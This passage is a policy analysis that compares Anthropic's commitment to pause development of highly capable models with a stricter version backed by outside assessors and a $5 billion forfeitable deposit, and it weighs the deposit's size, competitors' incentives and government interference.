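| Trigger | Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor soon will | Outside assessors find that a model has crossed the threshold. They presume that the company leads unless they find that a named competitor will cross it within six months |
| Action | Delay development and release "as needed" | Within seven days, stop training more capable models and release nothing new until the assessors accept the company's safety case or find that it no longer leads |
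| Verifier | None named for this promise | Three assessors from different organisations, with access to training records and computer use. Every month they publish a yes-or-no verdict that the company can't redact |
| Penalty | None stated | If two assessors find a breach, an independent trustee gives the company's $5 billion deposit to charity |
| Changes | Anthropic may publish a new policy on the day it takes effect | The company must give a year's notice before weakening the promise |

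The presumption in the first row reverses the burden of proof. Anthropic's wording lets the company continue when it is uncertain about competitors, while the explicit version requires it to wait. The company can still resume if a rival is catching up, which addresses Anthropic's objection to pausing while others move ahead.

The deposit is a reducible cost, because the company gets the money back if it keeps its promise for the full term. The deposit must be larger if the assessors are less likely to notice a breach. If the company could earn an extra $3 billion by breaking the promise and had a 75% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $4 billion, so a $5 billion deposit would be enough. At a 50% chance, the penalty would have to exceed $6 billion. Giving the assessors better access can therefore reduce the deposit needed. Forfeited money should not go to competitors,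 because they would then have a reason to make false accusations.

Publishing the rule in advance also has a drawback, because a rival would know that the leader had to stop and might use the time to catch up. The rival might also exaggerate its own progress to make the assessors end the pause, or hide its progress to prolong it. The assessors would therefore need access to the rival as well, or at least reliable information about its computing power. A foreign government would also want to know what the company would do if its own government ordered it to resume. The company could promise to announce that the pause had ended, if the law allowed it, but it could not promise to disobey the order.
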